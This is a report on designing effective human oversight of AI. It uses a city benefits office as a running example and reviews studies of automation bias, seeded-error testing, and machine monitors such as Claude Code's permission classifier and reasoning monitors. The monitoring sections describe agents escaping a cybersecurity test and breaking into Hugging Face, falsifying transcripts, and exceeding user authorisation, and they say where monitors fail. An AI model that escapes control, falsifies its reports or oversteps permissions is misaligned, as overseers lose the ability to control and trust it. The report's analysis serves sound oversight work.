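An organisation can put people in several positions at once. The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the task, here deciding on benefits, from oversight of the task, and divides oversight into at least three layers. People in the real-time layer correct or halt single outputs before they do harm. People in the systemic layer look at patterns across many cases and change the model, the staffing or the task itself. People in the compliance layer enforce legal and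 contractual duties, for instance by ordering the supplier to retrain the model.

Staff in every layer monitor, assess the risk, decide whether to intervene and act, and they can pass a problem to another layer. Suppose three clerks each reverse a refusal of a self-employed applicant in the same week. To each clerk it looks like a single odd case, but an analyst who sees all three can ask the software company to stop the model from proposing such refusals. If the company is slow, the city's data protection officer can insist on it.

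The layers are roles, so one person can fill several, but Baum and Laux explain why this is risky. A clerk whose approval the process requires is part of that process and has an interest in clearing the queue, which makes the clerk a poor judge of whether the process works. After a year of reading the model's proposals, the clerk may also have come to suspect the kinds of files it flags and find its mistakes reasonable. Baum and Laux recommend giving the systemic or compliance role to someone independent, and showing frontline staff where their judgements differ from an independent benchmark.

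Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, filling in the template showed that two people shared the oversight and that each might leave it to the other. The template can therefore expose gaps in oversight, but it is still unknown whether organisations that use it make fewer errors.

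### Choosing by stakes, reversibility, speed and volume

The choice should start with how much harm one wrong decision would do and how fully it could be undone. If the harm is serious and hard to undo, a person should review the case before the decision takes effect, preferably with their approval required. If a mistake is easy to fix, as when software sends an email to the wrong department, periodic audits are enough. But a mistake can be undone only if somebody notices it. A rejected job applicant may never learn that a program misread their CV, so an error that would take a minute to correct can become permanent.

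A system may act too fast for people to oversee it in the way the stakes require. Nobody can approve emergency braking as it happens, so people have to set its limits in advance. Ride-hailing apps also assign trips too quickly for anyone to review each one. WIE International, a foundation that is suing Uber in the Netherlands, claims that the company's automated trip allocation and pay-setting breach Article 22 and that no exception applies. If that claim succeeds, Uber could not defend itself by arguing that human review would be too slow. When a decision needs human approval but the system leaves no time for it, the designer has to slow the process down, restrict what the system may do, or leave the task to people.

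To check whether staff can handle the volume of decisions, the designer multiplies the number of decisions by the time a proper review takes and compares the result with the available staff hours. The EDPS points out that review time depends on the question the reviewer must answer. Checking that a photo shows a person driving, for example, takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence.

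When reviewers don't have enough hours for their caseload, the easiest response is to keep the gate and give them less time per case. This is also the worst response, because the organisation can then claim that a human decided every case when the reviewers had no time to decide any of them. It would be more honest to hire staff, send fewer cases to the gate, or move openly to a switch where the law allows it.

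### The benefits office's 33 hours

In the benefits office, the stakes are high because applicants may depend on the money for food and rent. A wrong refusal is only partly reversible, since the office can pay arrears but can't undo an eviction. A decision can also wait a few days. These factors all favour a gate on refusals, and the only factor against it is volume. Reviewing all 1,000 refusals for ten minutes each would take 167 hours a month, about five times the hours the office has available.

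Thirty-three hours of review time allows two minutes for each of the 1,000 refusals, or ten minutes for about 200 of them, with the other 800 sent out unreviewed. If the 200 are picked at random, they will contain about 30 of the 150 wrong refusals. Even perfect reviewers could catch only those 30, so two-minute reviews of every refusal do better if they catch more than one in five of the wrong ones.

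Picking the most doubtful files for longer review improves the result. Suppose the 200 most doubtful files contain 90 of the wrong refusals, and clerks catch 80% of errors in ten minutes but only 40% in two. Ten-minute reviews of those 200 files then correct 72 wrong refusals a month, 12 more than two-minute reviews of all 1,000. But 800 people receive a refusal that no human has considered, including 60 who were entitled to the money. The EDPS considers sampling a practical option in high-volume fields such as welfare, but warns that people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices.

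The law may settle the choice. Unless a statute authorises automated refusals, Article 22 forbids the office from sending those 800 letters, even if the arrangement corrects more errors overall. Two-minute approvals are safer under the wording of Article 22, but after the Uber ruling the office would have to show that its clerks contributed something in those two minutes.

A better arrangement matches the review time to the difficulty of each refusal. Suppose 500 of the refusals rest on a single fact, such as an income above the limit that the applicant declared on the form. A clerk can check the figure against the form in a minute. The other 500 involve things like irregular earnings or an unclear household and need ten minutes each. Together they take about 92 hours a month, plus a few more for someone independent to re-examine a random sample. A fixed rule should sort the files, because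 a model that decided which ones got only a minute would be making an important decision without human approval.

This is nearly three times the current hours. Until the city finds the extra hours, the clerks can check the 500 simple refusals and 148 of the others each month, and about 350 files are added to a queue. Some of the people waiting are entitled to the money and go without it, much as if the office had refused them. The city could protect them by paying provisional support to everyone who waits longer than a month, though some of the payments would go to people who don't qualify.

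## Checking that the human overseer can catch and correct errors

Every plan for the benefits office depends on how many wrong refusals the clerks catch. The 40% catch rate for a two-minute review was an assumption. A real office has to measure its own rate, which depends on the clerks, the screen they use, the time they get and the kinds of mistake the model makes.

### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat risk reduction as the main purpose of oversight. They conclude that a person needs four things to reduce risk: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

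Causal power means that the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. Someone who can only watch lacks it, and so does someone with what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, such as a stop button that doesn't work. In the benefits office's override test, the three overrides that an overnight update undid were pseudo-options. Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not necessarily everything, to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it out, which an exhausted or distracted person may not manage. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. A racist who oversees university admissions could have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and use them to rank applicants of colour lower.

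One missing condition can make the others useless. In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car did not alert its driver to take control until 0.2 seconds before the collision. The driver had controls but too little time to use them, and had stopped supervising the car after almost 20 minutes of automatic driving.

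In the benefits office, the weakest condition is epistemic access. If a refusal rests on a missing payslip that the employer never sent, the on-screen summary doesn't show that the refusal is wrong, so even a more careful clerk would approve it. The clerks' intentions are also a concern. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who has to invite the best candidates and also watch for unfairness, two duties that can conflict. The clerks may face a similar conflict because they have a queue to clear.

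Paperwork can make this worse. If clerks must file a report when they override the system but not when they approve its decision, those who doubt they could explain an override may let a wrong refusal pass. The EDPS adds that people hold back for fear the system will turn out to have been right. Sterz and colleagues do expect people to pay more attention when they have to justify their conduct. The office could remove the imbalance by asking for written reasons on a random sample of decisions, including approvals.

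Sterz and colleagues hold that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible. An effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. On this view, a clerk who could not have known about the payslip is not morally responsible for the refusal, which matters when an organisation later looks for someone to blame.

All four conditions can be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough. Gaube and colleagues describe three things an organisation might want from an overseer, each harder than the last: taking over when the system fails, detecting bad outputs, and achieving better results together with the system than either would alone. An office can measure how often its clerks detect bad outputs and whether the clerks and the model together do better than the model alone.

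### Oversight as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to measure how well overseers catch errors. Psychologists use this theory to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present. In the benefits office, the signal is an error in a proposed refusal. The hit rate is the share of wrong refusals that clerks overturn, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct refusals they overturn.

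Suppose the hit rate is 40% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. Of the 150 wrong refusals in a month, clerks catch 60 and miss 90. They also overturn 85 of the 850 correct refusals, giving money to people who don't qualify. Fewer than half of the 145 refusals they overturn were wrong.

Poor results like these can have two causes, which the theory separates. Imagine that each file gives the clerk an impression, weak or strong, that something is off. Wrong refusals give a stronger impression on average, but there is overlap, because some right refusals look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The clerk overturns a refusal when the impression passes a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression from wrong refusals and the average from right ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off. It is zero halfway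 between the averages, and positive if the clerk wants stronger evidence than that before overturning anything. If the impressions follow two normal curves of equal width, both numbers follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Z(0.40) is −0.25 and Z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.03 and c about 0.77. The clerks can tell wrong refusals from right ones, though not well (a d′ of zero would mean they could not do so at all). The positive c means that they lean towards leaving the model's proposal alone.

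Clerks can catch more of the model's errors either by overturning its refusals on weaker evidence or by getting better at telling wrong refusals from right ones.

| Reviewers | d′ | c | Wrong refusals caught (of 150) | Right refusals overturned (of 850) | Correct outcomes (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | – | 0 | 0 | 850 |
| Present clerks | 1.03 | 0.77 | 60 | 85 | 825 |
| Stricter clerks | 1.03 | 0.26 | 90 | 186 | 754 |
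| Better clerks | 2.00 | 0.77 | 89 | 33 | 906 |

Stricter clerks and better clerks catch almost the same number of wrong refusals. But compared with the current clerks, stricter clerks make 101 more wrong awards and better clerks make 52 fewer.

Accuracy is a bad way to judge review because it ignores how bad each kind of mistake is. The last column shows that the present clerks produce fewer correct outcomes than no review at all. Leaving staff time aside, their review is still worthwhile if wrongly refusing someone is at least 1.4 times as bad as wrongly paying someone (85 divided by 60). Making the clerks stricter is worthwhile only if a wrong refusal is at least about 3.4 times as bad. That may well be true for income support, but the city should decide it openly and not leave it to each clerk's temperament.

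The city can also reduce the harm from false alarms by giving each overturned refusal a ten-minute second check before any payment. This would add about 24 hours of work a month with the present clerks and about 46 with the stricter ones, and the city would make fewer wrong awards in both cases.

An instruction may be enough to make clerks stricter, but making them better at telling errors from correct cases usually takes more time, better information or training. For example, if ten-minute reviews caught 80% of the errors at the same false-alarm rate, d′ would be about 2.1.

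The design of the screen can unintentionally shift the criterion. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between these groups. But people who saw recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people who worked alone, while those who explored the evidence did not. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect their criterion.

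A hit in this experiment meant that the participant found a real theme, so the results don't measure how often people catch an AI's mistakes. They do suggest that an office could redesign its screen, see the same accuracy as before, and miss a change in who gets the wrong decisions. Participants also took longer without a recommendation, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 with a bare recommendation.

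For all these calculations, a company must first decide which rankings were unfair, or it can't count how many its recruiters missed. Langer, Baum and Schlicker note that measuring how well people detect unfairness requires choosing a standard of fairness. That choice is hard in hiring. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that an overseer who has to protect candidates' fundamental rights is not bound by the provider's statistical measure of fairness and must consider EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics.

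### What the experiments have found

The largest experiment here comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues showed 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany twelve pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and had them choose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back, so the researchers knew how each had performed. They paid each professional according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, and the rest saw recommendations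 from a "fair" model that used neither.

The professionals followed the generic model as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias in the final choices but left nationality bias in place, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences.

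The payment rule probably contributed to this result. The generic model predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 85%), so participants could earn more by following it. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. This looks more like a problem of intentions than of detection, and a clearer on-screen warning would not solve it. Participants also asked for better guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers this guidance, along with data on their own performance and possible biases.

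In another experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés with advice from simulated AI models, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. Participants saw a job description and five candidates: two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one unqualified candidate, whom the researchers added to disguise the study's purpose (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people with no AI or a neutral one chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. Those with a moderately biased model favoured the same race it did, and those with a severely biased one chose the candidates it recommended about 90% of the time.

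Since only one of the five candidates was unqualified, choosing a candidate the model favoured was seldom an obvious mistake. The bias becomes visible only over many choices, so someone has to look at the totals. A recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time has little to detect. This matters because 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review, according to a survey cited in the university's release.

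Professional experience is of limited help in catching AI errors. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience.

A comparison of military cadets with the public is more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, classify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as tail shape. After a first answer, the cadets usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, similar to the cadets in age and education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, that advice led cadets to switch to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in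 9.0%. In trials where the AI's advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for factors such as practice scores.

The cadets had studied AI and military decision-making, and this training may explain the gap. However, the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI tools spread widely in between. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% right in the practice rounds, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. Adjusting for practice scores partly corrects for this difference. Kahn and colleagues also classed about 45% of trials in each group as rejections of correct advice, so the cadets showed no advantage on that measure. The researchers caution that some of these participants may simply have been confident in their first answer.

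Child welfare experts in the UK have also successfully corrected erroneous algorithmic advice, according to The Parliament Magazine. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the model gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people who could choose only from the set were more accurate.

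In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans recruited online to decide parole cases alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on African-American and on white candidates fell from 27 percentage points when deciding alone to 17 with the recommendations and 11 with the chart added. This favourable result is weaker than it looks. Overall accuracy stayed close to 60% in all three conditions, and the chart did not significantly reduce agreement with the AI.

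Each participant decided eight cases alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and chance alone produces larger gaps over fewer cases. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 percentage points over eight cases, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues report a simulation in which the unequal numbers made no significant difference, but the gaps they measured are so close to what chance predicts that the chart may have had no effect.

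Overseers can also fail because they redo the AI's task instead of overseeing it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) describes four workshops with 12 people who had graded student work. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon found they could not finish this way, and many felt frustrated or useless. One said the layout of the answers had led them to revert "to old habits of grading exams".

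On reflection, they preferred to focus on certain answers, such as those where the AI was unsure or where a strict mark would make a student fail. Two of the four groups designed a screen with no accept button for individual answers, so that overseers would not feel obliged to judge each one. Nobody has yet shown that these screens help people catch more errors. The screens also suit overseers who monitor a system (on the loop) better than those who must approve its decisions (in the loop). In the benefits office, a clerk must approve every refusal before it goes out, so the clerk has to consider every file and is meant to repeat some of the model's work.

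### Green's objection and the replies

Sterz and colleagues summarise a review of 41 policy documents by the policy scholar Ben Green. He found that many policies permit a risky algorithm as long as a person oversees it. The evidence suggests that people often can't do this reliably, so Green concludes that the requirement leaves much of the risk in place and helps to legitimise inadequate systems by making them look safe. He wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on their oversight.

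The benefits office shows how this can happen. A supplier admits that 15% of the model's proposed refusals are wrong but says a clerk will check every one. Reassured, the city council buys the model. If caseworkers without the model made fewer wrong refusals than the 90 a month that now get past the clerks, the council has increased the number of wrong refusals, partly because it was promised human review.

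Wilson and colleagues similarly write in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that rules calling for humans in the loop fall short, because people could not adequately identify and mitigate the AI's biases. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that organisations often buy AI to outperform human experts, then appoint the same experts to correct it.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. Operators have caught errors in some settings, and researchers keep finding designs that help them. Sterz and colleagues see this as a reason to work out what makes oversight effective, since legislators will require it anyway. Another reply is that review can be worth having even when it is a bad reason to adopt a system. If the benefits office abolished review and kept the model, 150 people a month would lose out instead of 90.

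Green's argument therefore counts against using oversight to justify a weak system, and much less against oversight itself. In practice, it matters whether anyone tests the overseers before the system goes live. The Parliament Magazine article, published while the AI Act was still a proposal, recommended making randomised trials of human oversight part of the approval of high-risk systems, and not deploying any system whose biases human oversight can't prevent. The Act as adopted doesn't require such trials, but a city can require them in its contract with the supplier.

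### A test with seeded errors

The override test used fictitious files with a note telling the clerk that the refusal was wrong. A seeded-error test leaves out the note. The office slips files with known answers into the ordinary queue and records what the clerks do. It could proceed as follows:

1. Start from closed cases in which an appeal or a careful re-examination settled the right answer. Change the names and details, and have two experienced caseworkers confirm the answer separately. The errors should be ones the model really makes, including some that it makes with high confidence.
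2. Add right refusals, so that the office can calculate a false-alarm rate.
3. Choose the numbers. With 92 wrong refusals, the office can measure a hit rate near 40% to within 10 percentage points either way. With 138 right ones, it can measure a false-alarm rate near 10% to within 5 points. Together these take less than eight hours at two minutes per file, which the office can spread over three months. The margins will be wider if clerks differ a lot from one another.
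4. Write down the pass marks, and what will happen if the clerks miss them, before the test starts.
5. Tell clerks that the queue contains test files, but not which ones. Over three months the share of wrong refusals in the queue rises only from 15% to about 17%, so clerks have little reason to be more suspicious than usual.
6. Block all letters and payments from the test files, and don't alter any real applicant's file.
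7. Report results for the whole office. If there are ten clerks, each sees about nine seeded errors, which is too few to judge anyone. Afterwards, show the clerks what they missed, since practice with system errors can help people recognise them later.

The results should determine the remedy. Suppose clerks catch only 10% of the seeded errors and overturn 1% of the correct refusals. Their d′ is about 1.04, nearly the same as that of clerks with rates of 40% and 10%. They detect errors about as well but rarely act on them, so training them to spot mistakes would help little. The manager should look at targets, reporting rules and what happened to the last person who overrode the model. If instead clerks catch 40% of the errors and overturn 35% of the correct refusals, their d′ is about 0.13, and they are close to guessing. Those clerks need more time or information. If the office can't provide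 either, it should stop relying on them to catch errors.

Such a test doesn't show whether the model and clerks together do better than caseworkers did before. To find out, the office could run a randomised trial, assigning each application by chance to either caseworkers without the model or clerks with it. Independent staff would then re-examine a sample from each group without knowing which was which. This would give the council the comparison it needs, given Green's argument.

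Seeded errors also cover only known kinds of mistake. Successful appeals and random re-examinations should supply new kinds to seed. Clerks may learn to recognise invented applicants, for example by their lack of history in other city databases, so the files need convincing backgrounds.

Where there is no agreed right answer, as in hiring, a company can test for consistency. It can put the same CV into different shortlists under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds and compare how often recruiters choose it. A large difference is hard to defend under almost any standard of fairness, even though the test doesn't show who the best candidate was.

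### Signs of failure between tests

Between tests, which may be months apart, the office can monitor overrides in its logs. An override rate near zero is the clearest warning because it limits how high the hit rate can be. If 150 of 1,000 proposed refusals were wrong and clerks overrode only 10, they caught at most 7% of the errors, even if every override was correct. This calculation needs an independent estimate of the model's error rate, since 10 overrides would be plenty if the model had made only five mistakes. The estimate should come from a random sample that someone re-examines properly.

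Override rates tend to fall as a system improves, partly because there is less to correct and partly because people stop checking. Sterz and colleagues cite the term "learned carelessness" for the effect of inattention having no bad consequences for a while. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. Applicants may still be better off. If the supplier halved the model's errors to 75 a month and the clerks stopped catching any, 75 people would be wrongly refused each month, compared with 90 now. But the office could no longer claim that a human had considered the applicants' cases.

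Very short review times are the other warning sign, including when people approve an AI agent's actions one click at a time. The office can time a few careful clerks to find out how long it takes just to read a file. If reading takes a minute but half of all approvals come within ten seconds, clerks are approving files they haven't read. Long times are less informative because a clerk may leave a file open during lunch. The office can also check whether approvals speed up towards the end of a shift and whether one or two clerks make nearly all the overrides.

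When these signs appear, the office should run the next seeded test early. If the hit rate has collapsed, it should treat all refusals since the last satisfactory test as unreviewed and re-examine them, starting with the people who have gone longest without money.

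## Using machine monitors, and what cannot be left to them

If tests show that the clerks catch only 40% of wrong refusals, the office could also use software to look for errors. A machine monitor can check all 1,000 files in an afternoon without tiring. AI companies already use monitors to supervise coding agents, and there are now some figures on how often these monitors fail.

### How monitors work

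Some monitors check a system's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, runs commands on a developer's computer, and by default it used to ask the user to approve them one at a time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a language model used as a classifier checks the riskier commands before they run. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a command, a second stage checks it again, reasoning step by step before deciding.

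In Anthropic's tests of this early version, adding the classifier's second stage cut the share of harmless commands blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous commands that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to allow something it should block. A monitor in the benefits office could likewise receive the application, the documents and the eligibility rules but not the model's stated reason for refusing.

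Other monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer or act. A second model can search this text for mistakes or signs of a harmful plan. Anthropic regards this as a complement to checking actions. A reasoning monitor may catch a bad plan whose individual steps look harmless, and an action classifier may catch a harmful step that doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

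A third approach is to monitor the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers with which it computes. A small classifier called a probe can learn to recognise patterns in them. Probes take little computing power to run. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each built systems in which probes check everything and a language model examines only what they flag. Both systems look for users who are trying to misuse the model, not for bad intentions in the model itself.

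Newer tools describe activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The first writes the description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from it. Because the second model has only the description to work from, training rewards informative descriptions, but it doesn't guarantee that every statement in them is true.

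A monitor's alarm must also lead to a response. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can trigger automated safeguards or human review. Claude Code uses both. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

Whether a person can deal with the alarms depends heavily on how rare real problems are. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 83% of dangerous commands and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. Every 10,000 commands would produce about 40 false alarms and, on average, less than one real alarm. Someone who reviewed every alarm would find nothing wrong about 49 times out of 50 and would soon come to expect that. At the benefits office, 15% of the proposed refusals are wrong, so most of a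 good monitor's alarms would be real.

### People and a classifier on the same commands

In August 2026 Anthropic began making the classifier the default for most of its individual and team subscriptions. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change.

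Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected only 143 of these 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

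The testers would have added very little as a second check. They blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The commands the classifier missed were, if anything, harder for people to spot than the rest. An organisation that has a tired reviewer check what a good monitor allows shouldn't expect the reviewer to catch what the monitor misses.

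The study may understate what people can do, because the testers worked in a test environment and developers may look harder when their own database is at risk. The comparison also counts hits but not false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from the earlier tests suggests that Anthropic's classifier is far from blocking everything, although those tests used an older version and different commands.

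Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment. Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they see, though this doesn't prove carelessness, since most of those commands are probably safe. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, so some users have stopped reviewing altogether. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. It found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This gap is weaker evidence than the experiment because users may choose the classifier for different kinds of work and because a model did the grading.

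Anthropic sells the product and ran or commissioned these tests. It draws limited conclusions from them and still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

People are much more critical when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole task, and they reject 39% of plans. A plan comes up once, before the work begins, and concerns something the user cares about, whereas approval prompts can arrive hundreds of times a day. Some rejections must reflect taste, since a user can dislike a safe plan. Nobody has shown that people who review plans catch more dangers. Still, the figures suggest that an organisation with limited human attention should use it on a few decisions that people can judge as a whole.

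### Recognising danger and checking permission

The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment looked dangerous even without context. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an earlier version of the classifier on cases where the danger depended on what the user had authorised. For instance, a user asks the agent to cancel one of their old jobs on a shared computer, where colleagues have jobs with similar names. The agent may cancel the user's job but not a colleague's, even though the two commands look almost the same.

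Ji and colleagues ran 128 such requests and examined the 253 actions in which the agent tried to change something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and the system let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81%. Part of the reason was that the classifier never checked 36.8% of the 253 actions. These were routine file changes, which the design exempts on the grounds that developers can review them later. A later version had the same exemption, according to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an October study of approval systems for coding agents.

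The classifier also did badly on the actions it did check. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and about 32% of the authorised ones. In signal detection terms, its sensitivity on these tasks was roughly zero, though the agent's repeated attempts at blocked commands inflate the 32% figure. On high-risk systems, it blocked more unauthorised actions but also many more authorised ones, so it was no better at telling the two apart.

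Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their results with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which came from ordinary work. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and tested one model on four kinds of task. They also didn't give the same cases to human reviewers, so the results don't show that people would have done better.

Both sets of results would make sense if the classifier is good at recognising danger but poor at judging what a user has authorised. Anthropic's own analysis supports this reading. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, one user's request to clean up a proposed code change was not permission to overwrite the project's history.

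A benefits monitor could fail in a similar way. It might flag refusals that look odd, such as those with conflicting income figures, but miss ordinary-looking refusals that the eligibility rules don't support. The office should therefore test a monitor on both odd-looking and ordinary-looking errors before buying it.

### Faithful reasoning and monitorable reasoning

Reading a model's reasoning can give earlier warning than checking its actions. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that its current reasoning monitor, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

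OpenAI made that estimate itself, in hindsight. Henry also cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. People who use a monitor that relies on a model's account of its own work need some assurance that the account is genuine.

Even a genuine account may not be faithful or monitorable. It is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is *monitorable*, for a particular monitor and a particular problem, if the monitor can use it to detect the problem in new cases better than a simple baseline would. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use two case studies to support their argument that evidence for one property does not establish the other.

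In the first, models analysed code for security flaws. The researchers found a pattern in one model's activations that matched a step in its written reasoning. When they suppressed the pattern, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the written step was related to the model's computation.

Li and colleagues then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury received the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For one model's analyses, its grades were right 42% of the time, while answering "correct" every time would have scored 53%. Across all three models whose analyses it graded, the jury marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case it accepted a coherent explanation of a flaw that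 did not exist. More faithful reasoning would not have helped, because the jury had the reference answer and still misjudged the analysis.

In the second study, by contrast, models answered factual questions after reading that an expert endorsed a wrong option. A monitor correctly identified whether the model had switched to the wrong answer in all 22 test cases. But a rule that looked only at the final answer would have done just as well, and seven attempts to locate the cause inside the model failed, so nobody could tell whether the written reasoning was faithful.

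The distinction matters to anyone buying such a system, because a supplier might prove that the benefits model's stated reasons reflect its computation without showing that a monitor reading them can find the wrong refusals. Even if the monitor found nearly all of the wrong refusals, that would not make the stated reasons safe to copy into a letter to the applicant. Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about monitoring should state which property it concerns, what material the monitor received, and which steps of the argument they tested and which they assumed. The office could require this in its contract. It should also ask whether the monitor reads the full reasoning or a summary, since a summary may leave out hesitations and corrections.

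Written reasoning may also become less useful for monitoring as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning internally, a monitor that reads only the text will miss more of it.

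This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned to monitors that read a model's internal activity. The company now runs monitors in production that are built on tools for translating activations into text, but as of December 2026, Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A benefits office may be unable to use such monitors anyway, because they require access to the model's internals, which a supplier building on another firm's model often lacks.

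### What the law asks of people

Even if a future monitor were far better than any clerk, the AI Act would not let the city appoint it as the overseer, because the overseers in Article 14 are "natural persons", meaning human beings. A provider can build a monitor into the system as a tool to help them, but the city still has to name the people who use it.

The requirement serves a purpose beyond accuracy. Even an accurate monitor has no authority to decide claims and can't be held accountable for anything. A council committee can ask the head of the benefits office why 15 entitled people received refusals that nobody read, and can discipline or replace the head if the answer is poor. The committee can also switch off the monitor, but doing so doesn't give those 15 people anyone who has to justify what happened to them.

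Someone also has to choose how sensitive the monitor is, what it checks and what happens to the files it doesn't flag. These choices determine who gets a human review. If the city never examines the software company's default settings, it has handed the company part of its discretion without deciding to. The city should name an official who approves the settings and can explain them.

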